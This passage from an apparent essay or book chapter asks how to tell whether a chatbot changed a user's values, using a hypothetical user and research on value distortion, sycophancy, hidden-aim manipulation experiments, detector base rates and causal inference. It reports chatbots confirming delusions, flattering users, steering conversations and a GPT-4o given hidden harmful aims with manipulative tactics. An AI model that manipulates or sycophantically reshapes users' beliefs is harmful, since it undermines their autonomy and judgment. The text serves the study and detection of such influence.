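An AI system that reads someone's conversations has much more to go on than a few choices, so it might seem able to avoid these difficulties. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested how well AI can infer people's values from their conversations and how people react to the results. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a bot called Day for about a month, sending it an average of 159 messages about their daily lives. They also filled in the PVQ-RR. An AI model then read each person's chats and predicted their answers to the same 57 items.

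The model gave the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Random guessing would come within one point 44% of the time if all six answers were equally common. Agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from .01 to .48 across the 19 values and was .26 for care for nature.

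Some of the errors came from treating silence as indifference. One man rated his wish for his country to be secure and stable at 5 out of 6, but the model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up. Other errors came from reading too much into circumstances. The model took another participant's cheap kebab lunch as a sign that he didn't care about being wealthy, though people also buy cheap lunches because they are short of money. A woman who rated her care for nature at 5 received a 2, which she thought was fair in a way because she cared a lot but did little about it. The model had more evidence than most assessors will have, but it still had to guess how much of what people said and did came from their values.

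The questionnaire isn't a perfect standard either. After reading the model's reasons, a few participants realized they had misunderstood an item. When Yun and colleagues showed people two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 thought the chart based on their own answers represented them better, and five chose the AI's.

Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, and the model's explanations could be very persuasive. When the man who had rated national security at 5 read why the model had given him a 2, he agreed with it and said he just didn't think about the subject. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. Yun and colleagues treat his response as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own.

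If an AI read Mara's eight months of conversations, it would find a lot about rents and perhaps very little about owls. It might conclude that she no longer cares about nature, even if it was the chatbot that kept changing the subject. Her brother could use the AI's profile of her to decide what to ask, but he shouldn't show it to her until she has answered, because she might come to agree with it.

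## What the conversation record can show

If Mara lets someone read her conversations with the chatbot, that person can check things she can't reliably remember. The log contains what each of them wrote, in order and usually with dates. The reader might find, for example, that the chatbot first mentioned local rents in week three and Mara did in week four, which no questionnaire or bank statement would reveal.

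People's memory is a poor substitute for the conversation record. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested how well people remembered whether an idea, or the text that developed it, had come from them or from a chatbot. They were most accurate when they had worked without AI, and least accurate when AI had helped with only the ideas or only the text. They remembered the source of ideas less well than the source of text, and they were overconfident. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) describes how users can similarly come to believe, over repeated exchanges, that a goal the system suggested was their own idea. Most systems keep no record of who contributed what, so a reader has to work that out from the log.

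Logs are useful because they record real conversations about real concerns. But *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that nobody designed them to show whether a model's messages caused what the person later did. They are good evidence of what Mara read and when, but weaker evidence of how it affected her.

### Signs of risk in 1.5 million conversations

A study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, published in January 2026, shows how much an assessor can learn from transcripts alone. They sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as help with coding, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the severity of three kinds of potential distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

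Reality distortion means the AI could give the user a false picture of the facts. Value judgment distortion means the user leaves moral judgments to the AI, whose values could then displace the user's own. Action distortion means the user leaves value-laden decisions or acts to the AI, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

The table gives approximate numbers per 100,000 conversations. The figures for moderate and severe potential come from a summary by Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed Sharma and McCain. The last column counts conversations with signs that the distortion had happened. The model checked for these signs only where the potential was moderate or severe.

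| Distortion | Example of severe potential | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 410 | 76 | 48 |
| Value judgment | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 480 | 48 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 880 | 17 | 18 |

Severe potential for value judgment distortion appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. At least moderate potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on society and culture, but in under 1% of those on software.

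The model also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortions more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and severe deference to its authority in 1 in 3,900. Distortion was generally more common where these factors were stronger.

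To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, making 350 ratings. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale a rater who called everything "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe". Both figures measure how closely the model's ratings matched that person's, and neither rater could observe whether a user's values had changed.

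The scheme also measures something narrower than influence. Users who keep asking the AI for moral verdicts and accept them get high ratings for value judgment distortion, while users who push back get lower ones. Mara could get a rating of "none" if she argued with her chatbot every day, even if she slowly came round to its priorities. Someone else who asked an AI every evening whether they were a good person could get a rating of "severe" without their values changing.

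### When a risk counts as a change

A distortion of values counted as having actually happened only if, within a single conversation, the user adopted a value or moral position from the AI and then regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. The model was not allowed to infer this from the user's plans, or from a remark that they had integrated an idea into their thinking. Regret that the user attributed to a therapist or to life in general didn't count. In unclear cases, the default answer was "unknown".

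Under these rules, someone whose values an AI has subverted can never count as a case if they are happy with the result. The rules also treat "I've decided" as a sign of legitimate development and "you convinced me" as a possible sign of distortion. Mara's claim that she "just thought it through" would therefore help clear the chatbot, although it is weak evidence.

Sharma and colleagues counted a case as actual reality distortion if a user said that a false belief had become firmer. The user didn't also have to express regret, as they did for actual value distortion. This difference may partly explain why the study found hundreds of distorted beliefs and no distorted values. Sharma and colleagues warn that finding no cases doesn't mean there were none.

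They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. About 80% of the ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion were rated positively more often than average. Those with signs of actual value or action distortion were rated positively less often than average, which is unsurprising because regret was part of the definition. Those with signs of actual reality distortion were still rated positively more often than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, but the results suggest that Mara's enjoyment of her conversations should give an assessor little reassurance.

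(The comparison implies that the model did find some actual value distortion among the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues had been unable to find a real example on which to test that rule, so nobody knows how accurate those findings are.)

For privacy reasons, the study looked at each conversation in isolation. In a case like Mara's, a change spread over eight months might not be visible in any one conversation. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined much longer records. They collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. After reading samples, the researchers drew up 28 codes, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had an AI model apply them to every message, with the three preceding messages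 as context. On a sample the researchers also coded, their agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was .57, close to the .61 among the researchers themselves.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages in these logs showed signs of sycophancy. But Moore and colleagues had only cases in which something had gone wrong, and they left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the figure doesn't measure how much sycophancy an ordinary user gets. Similarly, finding flattery in 80% of the messages to Mara would mean little without a count from the logs of people whose values stayed the same.

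### Predicting a person's change from the text

To find out whether a transcript reveals how far someone's views moved, researchers need to measure those views separately. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, did this with 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100, in this case that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. For some participants, the model had a hidden aim that was harmful or helpful to them and instructions to use manipulative tactics, while for others it had no hidden aim.

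Talking to a model with a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a person moved towards the harmful belief. But when the researchers scored the transcripts with existing tools for detecting manipulation and persuasion, the scores barely correlated with how far each person had moved. Eight of the nine correlations were between −.05 and .04, and the ninth, for an overall rating of persuasiveness, was .14. This fits the finding by Akbulut and colleagues that more manipulative cues did not reliably bring more success.

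Part of the trouble may be that people disagree about what counts as manipulation. When two trained readers rated 17 of the conversations from 1 to 5 for manipulation, they gave the same rating to only six. Shen and colleagues add that the tools may still work well as intended, since a manipulative message can fail and a subtle one can succeed without being detected.

They then asked four AI models to predict each person's second rating from the transcript, the statement and the first rating. The correlation *r* between the predicted and actual shifts ranged from .38 to .46. This is far better than the detectors managed, and across a thousand people it is useful. For one person, the typical error that remains is

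SD × √(1 − *r*²)

where SD is the standard deviation of the shifts, about 22 points. With *r* = .46, this comes to 19.5 points. An assessor who read nothing and guessed the average shift for everyone would typically be off by 22 points, so the transcript reduces the error by only about a ninth. If the best model predicted that Mara had moved 10 points towards the housing plan, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 28 points away from it to 48 points towards it.

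Two of the four models predicted how far participants would move slightly less accurately than a guess of "no change" for everybody. Participants moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, so that guess would have been wrong by 15.7 points on average. GPT-4o was wrong by 14.3 points, DeepSeek by 15.6, Gemini by 15.9 and Llama by 16.6. Adding people's backgrounds and personality scores made little difference.

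The models also had consistent biases. GPT-4o put people's final ratings 1.3 points too low on average, while Llama put them 2.8 points too high, so two assessors could reach different conclusions just by using different models. All four models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may do better, but they would still need to be told where the person started, which Mara's brother doesn't know. The study also measured single beliefs minutes after a conversation, so it can't show how well a model would detect a lasting change in values.

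### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company ran a detector for severe value judgment distortion on all its conversations, and the true rate was 1 in 2,100. Suppose also, for illustration, that the detector flags 95% of real cases and correctly clears 95% of the other conversations. Among 2.1 million conversations, 1,000 would be real cases, and the detector would flag 950 of them. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the remaining 2,099,000, or about 105,000. Only 950 of the roughly 106,000 flagged conversations, or 0.9%, would be real cases.

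If the detector correctly cleared 99.9% of the others, there would be about 2,100 false alarms and the same 950 true ones. An alarm would then be right 31% of the time. The general formula is

share of alarms that are true = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the true rate, *s* is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of other conversations that it flags by mistake. When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*.

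The same arithmetic applies to the figure of 1 in 2,100, which counts conversations that a model rated as severe. If the model wrongly rated even 1 in 4,200 harmless conversations as severe, about half of its severe ratings would be mistakes. The check against 350 human ratings can't rule this out, because the researchers deliberately included many severe cases and used far too few conversations to measure such a small error rate. The model may also have missed real cases, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The figure covers only the potential for distortion, and nobody has measured how often an AI has actually distorted a person's values.

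Mara's brother already has reasons for suspicion, so she is more likely to have been affected than a random user. If one in five people in her position had been affected, and a detector could judge a whole log with 95% accuracy for both affected and unaffected users, an alarm would be right 83% of the time. No such detector exists for changed values, and running one on each conversation separately would add false alarms. If Mara had one conversation a day for eight months, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations would flag about 12 of her 240 even if all were harmless. Her brother could easily read those 12 in a row and mistake them for a campaign to change her values.

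### Reading Mara's conversations

Someone therefore has to read the log, preferably someone other than her brother. Before opening it, the reader should write down what would support the brother's suspicion and what would count against it. The reader should also ask someone who knows the planning dispute, but hasn't seen the log, to list the main considerations on each side. Without that list, it is hard to notice what the chatbot left out.

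The reader should go through the conversations about the forest in order, and also sample those about other things. Mara's first few weeks deserve particular attention because they may record, in her own words, what she cared about before the chatbot had much chance to influence her. For each consideration, the reader notes who raised it, when, and what the other party did next. An invented extract might look like this:

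| Week | Who raised it | What they raised | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mara | A friend can't find a flat | The chatbot offered to look up local rents, and she accepted |
| 4 | Chatbot | It calls the forest "the site" | Mara started using the phrase in week 9 |
| 5 | Chatbot | The forest is "mostly scrub" | Mara mentioned owls, but it said "scrub" again in weeks 6 and 9 |
| 14 | Mara | She asks for the best case against the plan | It gave four arguments and left out the owls |

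The evidence in this record is mixed. Mara's concern about housing came from her own life, which counts against her brother's suspicion. The chatbot's repeated use of "scrub" supports his suspicion, because Mara had given it reason to doubt that description. The chatbot also left out the owls, which is more serious than an ordinary omission because she had already told it about them and had asked for the other side. But a consideration that first appears in the log in week 5 may have reached her earlier from a newspaper or a neighbour, so the reader should also check her messages to friends.

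The record should also include the chatbot's offers and questions, because they affect where a conversation goes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026 and found that the model regularly tried to steer them, for example by asking questions or suggesting what to discuss next. The reader could count how many of the chatbot's offers led towards the case for housing and how many towards the case for the forest, and note which ones Mara took up. If it offered both equally and she chose housing each time, the direction came largely from her.

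A change in wording can help to date a change of view, but either can happen without the other. Mara might pick up "the site" from the chatbot and care about the forest as much as ever. She might also adopt its reasons and express them entirely in her own words, which a search for shared phrases would miss. In *IdeaLens* (2026), people wrote stories from scratch using ideas supplied by an AI. Pangram, a detector of AI wording, flagged only 8% of these stories, while a new detector trained to find AI ideas flagged 68%.

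Her brother's case would be much weaker if the record showed that Mara argued for the housing in her very first conversation, or changed her view during a month when she hardly used the chatbot. It would also be weaker if the chatbot's replies had favoured the forest and failed to persuade her, or had favoured housing only after she did, since they were then probably following her view. Evidence that she rejected many of its suggestions and checked its figures elsewhere would count against his case too. Whoever reads the record should look for these things as carefully as for flattery.

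A second reader should go through the same log independently, ideally without knowing Mara's current views or the reason for the review. A reader who knows her current views can easily see each step in the log as leading to them. The readers could use an AI model to find relevant passages, but the model may share the influence they are looking for, so they should also read a sample of the passages it did not select.

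Mara can help interpret the log once she has given her own account. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people who had talked with a chatbot for a month looked at charts of their message counts, topics and timing. The charts helped them recognise when they had started a conversation and when they had only responded. Mara might explain that she argued for the housing in week 12 to practise for a debate, a reason no reader could have guessed.

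Mara should read the plain text of her conversations before she sees anyone's labels for it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 488 people asked advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, the interface named the AI's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. These people moved 78% less towards the AI's aim than the others, and they thought its advice was more biased and its intentions worse. So if the assessor hands Mara a log with "guilt" and "flattery" written in the margins, her opinion of the chatbot afterwards will partly reflect the labels.

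### Privacy and missing records

Eight months of daily conversation probably contain Mara's health worries, her complaints about her brother, and other people's secrets. He shouldn't read the log without her permission, and he may not be the right person to read it even if she agrees. She could let an independent reader see it and report only on the passages about the forest and housing. This protects her privacy but limits the assessment, because the influence may have started in conversations about something else, such as her loneliness or her quarrel with the conservation group.

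Researchers make similar compromises. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, AI models read the conversations, and people saw only summaries of groups of conversations. These summaries were not always faithful to the originals. Moore and colleagues read the messages directly. A support organisation that supplied some of the logs first obtained the users' consent and removed identifying details.

Logs may also be incomplete. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study trends over a year. Mara may have deleted some conversations, used a second chatbot, or talked aloud to one that saved no transcript. She should export everything as soon as the question arises, in a searchable format rather than as screenshots. The export should include saved memories and custom instructions, because these affect what the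 chatbot writes. It may still leave out instructions that the company or an app's developer gave the model.

The reader should list the gaps by date before drawing conclusions. Missing conversations are unlikely to be random, because people delete what embarrasses them and save what they like. If the log has nothing from the six weeks in which Mara's letters changed, the calm conversations before and after don't show that nothing happened in between. The gap doesn't support her brother's suspicion either, unless separate evidence shows why the conversations are missing.

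## Deciding whether the AI caused the change

Suppose Mara's brother has good evidence that she now ranks people's need for homes above the forest, and that she didn't a year ago. To find out whether the chatbot caused the change, he has to compare her with a counterfactual, the person she would have been otherwise. He has several counterfactuals to choose from.

### Compared with what?

Mara's priority for housing over the forest is now 8 on an illustrative scale from 0 to 10. Perhaps it would be 4 if she had never used a chatbot, 6 if she had read the same facts in a leaflet, and 8 if she had discussed them with a well-informed neighbour. The chatbot's effect is then 4 points, 2 points or nothing, depending on the comparison, and all three answers are correct.

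The comparison with no AI suits Mara's brother, who wants to know whether she would still have her old priorities. The comparison with the leaflet suits someone who wants to know whether conversation has any effect beyond that of the information alone. Rahman and colleagues made this kind of comparison by giving their control group a fixed AI-written text, so their results don't compare AI with no AI. The comparison with the neighbour suits anyone who suspects that the chatbot influenced Mara more than people ordinarily influence one another.

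Mara's brother also has to fill in the details of each counterfactual. Without the chatbot, Mara might have spent the time reading a local newspaper that backs the housing plan, and she might still have heard the chatbot's arguments from other people who use it. No neighbour would have discussed planning with her every day for eight months, so her brother has to decide whether the imagined neighbour talks to her for as many hours as the chatbot did or only for the few hours a real neighbour would.

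### Attempts to define a baseline

Anyone building an AI system with limited influence has to choose in advance what to compare that influence against. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see in an online feed. A recommender trained to keep people engaged for a long time has an incentive to shift their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

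Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and the item she picks as another list, *x*ₜ. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's worth to her, *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ. They then measure how far the recommender has moved her by

*D* = Σ E[*u*ₜ · *x*ₜ − *s*ₜ · *x*ₜ]

where E means the expected value and *s*ₜ stands for the preferences she would have had if they had changed in a way that the designers trust. If Mara values a month of the chatbot's material at 7, and the Mara who never used it would value the same material at 2, that month adds 5 to *D*.

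They tried two versions of *s*ₜ. One was the person's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice because people's preferences change anyway. The other approximated "natural" change. Ideally, this would be how someone's preferences would develop if she could see everything available and fully controlled the process. Since nobody can, they used the preferences she would develop with a recommender that showed her items at random.

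The table gives results for simulated users, with each recommender's choices scored by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender's aim | Users' preferences at the time | Their initial preferences | Their preferences with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with all three scores counted equally | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

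The recommender optimized for long-term engagement scored highest on the preferences its users came to have and lowest on the preferences they would have had otherwise. Its *D*, the first column minus the last, is 8.58, compared with 0.71 for the recommender that was also optimized for the other preferences.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they warn that real people may change in more complicated ways. *D* also counts a change only if it affects how much someone likes what she is getting. If the chatbot altered Mara's view of religion but never discussed religion with her again, *D* would not count the change. A random recommender is not necessarily neutral either, because if most of the available articles favour housing, most of a random selection will too.

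Kanwal and Tran allow a wider choice of baseline and set a budget for influence. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at time *t*, π the AI system's way of behaving, and π₀ a reference way of behaving. The divergence at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀)

where *d* is some measure of distance. The system is acceptable only if the sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period stays within a budget *B*, and no single Δ(*t*) exceeds a cap, δ.

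Suppose the gap between Mara and her baseline grew by 0.1 each month until it reached 0.8 in the eighth month. The total would be 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.8 = 3.6. If the whole gap had opened in the first month and stayed, the total would be 6.4, and if it had lasted for only one month, 0.8. A lasting change therefore counts for more against the budget than a brief one of the same size. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap at any moment, so even a slow drift would eventually exceed the cap.

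The reference behaviour might be minimal intervention or, in education, that of a human tutor. An AI tutor would use none of its budget if it changed its students as much as a human tutor would, and in the same direction. Kanwal and Tran admit that a no-intervention baseline isn't good enough when a person's current course includes serious harm, such as addiction, discrimination or violence. If Mara had been drifting into a group that threatened council planners, a chatbot that drew her away would have diverged far from the baseline but done her good.

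A bad baseline can still give the right answer about causation. The chatbot would have caused Mara to leave the group, whatever anyone thought of the group. But the distance from the baseline does not measure damage.

### From a group to Mara

Suppose that over eight months, 12% of people who use a chatbot every day come to rank housing above nature, and 8% of people who don't use one do the same. (Both figures are invented.) If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 8 in every 100 users would have changed anyway, which leaves a net 4 of the 12 changes to the chatbot. The excess fraction is

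(0.12 − 0.08) / 0.12 = 1/3

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out when a conclusion like "there is a one-in-three chance that the chatbot changed Mara" is justified. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a suspected cause, given that both occurred. For Mara, this is the probability that she would have kept her old priorities without the chatbot.

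If users and non-users would have changed at the same rates under the same conditions, this probability is at least one-third. It may be higher because the chatbot could also prevent changes. In the extreme case, it would stop all 8 users who would otherwise have changed and cause 12 others to change. The rates would still be 12% and 8%, but the chatbot would have caused all 12 changes, so the probability for a user who changed would be 1.

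The figure is exactly one-third only if the chatbot never prevents anyone from changing, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. This seems reasonable for a poison, which seldom prevents a death. But an AI can plausibly keep people's values from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes a mathematical model of an assistant that learns a user's values from the past and reflects them back. At each step, the assistant moves her values, *V*, by α(*M* − *V*), where *M* is its out-of-date picture of them and α is the strength of its influence. If her values have moved from 3 to 5 while the assistant's picture is still at 3, and α is 0.1, it pulls her back by 0.2. The model assumes this effect and doesn't show that real assistants have it, but it illustrates why one-third is safer as a minimum than as an estimate.

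Courts have often asked whether a cause more than doubled the risk, because the excess fraction is then above one-half. Chatbot users in this example are only 1.5 times as likely to change, but the true probability that the chatbot caused a user's change could still be above one-half.

This reasoning fails if people who were going to change anyway are more likely to use chatbots. Suppose half the population uses them, and in an experiment that assigns chatbot use at random, 9% of the people without a chatbot change their values. Outside the experiment, 8% of non-users change, so 10% of users would have changed without a chatbot. Since 12% of users do change, the excess fraction for them is (12 − 10)/12, or one-sixth, which is half the original figure.

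Self-selection can also hide a cause. In an invented lawsuit described by Tian and Pearl, 16 of 1,000 people given a drug in a randomised trial die, compared with 14 of 1,000 not given it. The excess fraction is only one-eighth. But among people who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. At the randomised trial's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, about 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The non-users account for all 28, so no user would have died without the drug, which means it caused both users' deaths.

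Knowing more about a person narrows the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter limits from other measured characteristics, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) derives them from partial knowledge of what causes what. If Mara's rent has been steady, for instance, her brother should compare her with other people whose rent has been steady. Even then, the calculation considers only whether a person has changed at a fixed date, so it would count the chatbot as necessary even if Mara would have made the same change on housing by herself two months later.

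### Evidence from the case itself

Doctors have a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. Many use the Naranjo scale, published in 1981, which LiverTox, a reference work from the US National Institutes of Health, sets out in full. It has ten questions, including these five:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction appear after the drug was given? | +2 | −1 |
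| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient resumed the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 |

A score of 9 or more means the drug is a definite cause of the reaction, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or below a doubtful one. If Mara's change were a drug reaction, it might get 2 points for timing and 1 for the letters that confirm it, and lose 1 because there are other possible causes. With the remaining answers unknown, the total would be 2, or "possible".

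The scale was not designed for values, and it often works poorly for drugs. According to LiverTox, two reviewers who applied it to 225 cases of suspected liver injury agreed on only 45%. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 1,676 reactions in children and found that four of the ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time. Still, the scale's questions are a useful guide to what Mara's brother should look for.

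Timing is most useful for showing that the chatbot didn't start the change. If Mara wrote a passionate letter in favour of the housing a month before her first session, she had already begun to change, although the chatbot may have strengthened the change. A change that came after she started using the chatbot proves much less, because she used it every day, so anything that happened to her in those months came soon after a session.

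Dose could mean hours of use or the number of conversations about the forest. If her priorities shifted fastest in the months when she used the chatbot most, the chatbot may have caused the shift, or her growing interest in housing may have given her more to ask about. The best evidence would come from a change in use unrelated to her opinions, such as a broken phone or a fortnight without signal.

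If Mara's values moved towards what the chatbot favoured, that is some evidence that it caused the change, but the local paper and many of her neighbours may favour the same thing. The evidence is stronger if the chatbot's position was unusual. For example, if it regularly ranked homes for young families above homes for anyone else, and Mara now does too, fewer other sources could explain the match.

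Stopping and resuming use can provide the strongest evidence. If Mara's old priorities return when she gives up the chatbot and fade again when she goes back to it, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But an argument, unlike a drug, can keep affecting Mara long after she stops using the chatbot. The five-minute chats studied by Teng and colleagues may have changed people's moral verdicts for two weeks. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. So if Mara's old priorities don't return when she stops, her brother has learned little about whether the chatbot changed them.

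A break from the AI can also be too short for its influence to fade, which weakens the evidence. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient who became depressed again after resuming a drug they had stopped for only two weeks. About half of this drug leaves the body each week, so about a quarter of the earlier exposure remained. The report therefore calls the result supportive, not confirmatory. Nobody knows how quickly a chatbot's influence fades. If it halved every six weeks, about 79% would remain after a two-week break.

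Mara would also know when she had stopped, and she might expect to feel different. The Naranjo scale accounts for expectation by subtracting a point if the reaction returns when the patient takes a placebo, but there is no obvious placebo for a chatbot. Giving up the chatbot would also change her days in other ways. She might go back to the forest on Saturdays, for example. Her brother could reduce these problems by randomly choosing, with her consent, which weeks she uses the chatbot, and by having someone who doesn't know the schedule assess her priorities. She should also be free to refuse to resume, since resuming is meant to test whether the chatbot changes her again.

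### Rival causes

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year study, repeats Schwartz's list of three reasons adults' values change: events that affect a whole society, the physical decline of ageing, and life events such as marriage or retirement. Age is a weak explanation for Mara's change. Smallenbroek and colleagues found that concern for other people and nature grows with age, and *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports a shift towards social values among people who joined the study before their fifties. But such changes take years. They might make Mara care slightly more about people without homes, but they wouldn't explain a sharp turn in eight months. Life events are a better candidate. In *The structure of intraindividual value change*, age was only a marginal predictor of change once the analysis accounted for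 life events.

A new friend could be a separate cause of the change or part of how the chatbot caused it. If Mara met a housing campaigner at work and would have met her anyway, the friend is a separate cause. If the chatbot suggested going to the meeting where they met, the friend's influence is part of the chatbot's total effect compared with using no AI. Leaving that influence out would understate the chatbot's effect.

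It may also have taken both the friend and the chatbot to change Mara's values. Perhaps the friend made her care about housing and the chatbot convinced her that it mattered more than the forest. The Naranjo scale handles such cases badly because it assesses one drug at a time and ignores interactions, as *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* points out. If the change needed both influences, removing either one would have prevented it, so her brother can't divide the responsibility into shares that add up to 100%.

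Mara may also have sought out the chatbot because her values were already changing. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues followed new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Polish migrants to Britain in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new setting soon after they entered it. Values shifted further towards the setting more clearly among the migrants, whose lives had changed more. People choose a career more deliberately than they choose a chatbot, but Mara also chose what to discuss with it. Her brother should find out why she started using it and what she was reading at the time.

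A study can rule out self-selection by randomly assigning people to use AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers told participants to talk with a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. AI support shifted participants' preferences about whether to turn to an AI or a person, even when they hadn't chosen that support. Such preferences are narrower than values, but the result suggests that self-selection can't explain every association between using AI and wanting different things.

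If the chatbot mirrors its user, the influence may run the other way, from Mara to the chatbot. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, analysed 308,210 conversations in which Claude had to make subjective judgements. Where the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1% of the conversations in which it supported the user's values, 15.3% of those in which it reframed them, and 1.2% of those in which it strongly resisted them. The analysis couldn't establish who expressed the value first. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Values in the wild*, says that some of this mirroring is appropriate and some is sycophancy, and that the results don't distinguish between the two.

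A chatbot that only followed Mara's view could still have caused the change. She might have mentioned housing half-heartedly one evening, received warm agreement, and returned to the idea the next day with more confidence. Without the agreement, she might have forgotten it. An assistant that mirrored her long-standing views instead of her latest remark would have kept her loyal to the forest.

### Working out a probability for Mara

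Her brother can combine this evidence using Bayes' rule. He compares the hypothesis that Mara wouldn't have changed without the chatbot with the hypothesis that she would have changed anyway. For each piece of evidence, he divides its likelihood under the first hypothesis by its likelihood under the second to get a likelihood ratio, then multiplies his odds on the first hypothesis by that ratio. The likelihoods below are illustrative.

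The excess fraction gives him a starting probability of one-third, or odds of 0.5. That figure already accounts for her changing during the eight months and not before, so he mustn't count that again. But he can count the fact that she changed soon after the chatbot first mentioned the forest.

| Evidence | Likelihood if the chatbot made the difference | Likelihood if she would have changed anyway | Ratio | Probability that the chatbot made the difference |
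|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 33% |
| She changed soon after the chatbot raised the forest | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 43% |
| She had a friend who couldn't find a flat | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 27% |
| The chatbot put housing first for weeks before she did | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 43% |
| She changed faster in months of heavier use | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 48% |
| Her old priorities returned when she stopped and faded when she resumed | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 85% |

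The stopping-and-resuming pattern would change the result most, raising the probability from 48% to 85%. If the pattern didn't appear, the ratio would be 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, and the probability would fall only to 41%. On these figures, the pattern has only a 17% chance of appearing, so the trial would probably leave her brother nearly as unsure as before.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If users tend to be people who were already changing, and he starts from one-sixth, he reaches 27% before the trial and 69% after a positive result. He also shouldn't multiply ratios for overlapping evidence. The timing of the change and the order in which the arguments appeared may reflect the same fact. Without the ratio for timing, the final figure would be 79% instead of 85%.

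The calculation applies only to the comparison with no AI. To judge whether conversation did more than a leaflet with the same arguments would have, he would need a new starting point and new ratios. The order of the arguments would be almost no help, because the leaflet would also have put them to her first.

If Mara's old priorities come back whenever she stops using the chatbot, the chatbot probably caused the shift, but the shift may depend on her continuing to use it.

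## Deciding whether the influence was manipulation

Suppose Mara's brother concludes that the chatbot caused her values to change. A frank, well-informed friend might have caused the same change, so he still has to judge how the chatbot did it. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) describes manipulation as neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and calls a more precise definition "elusive".

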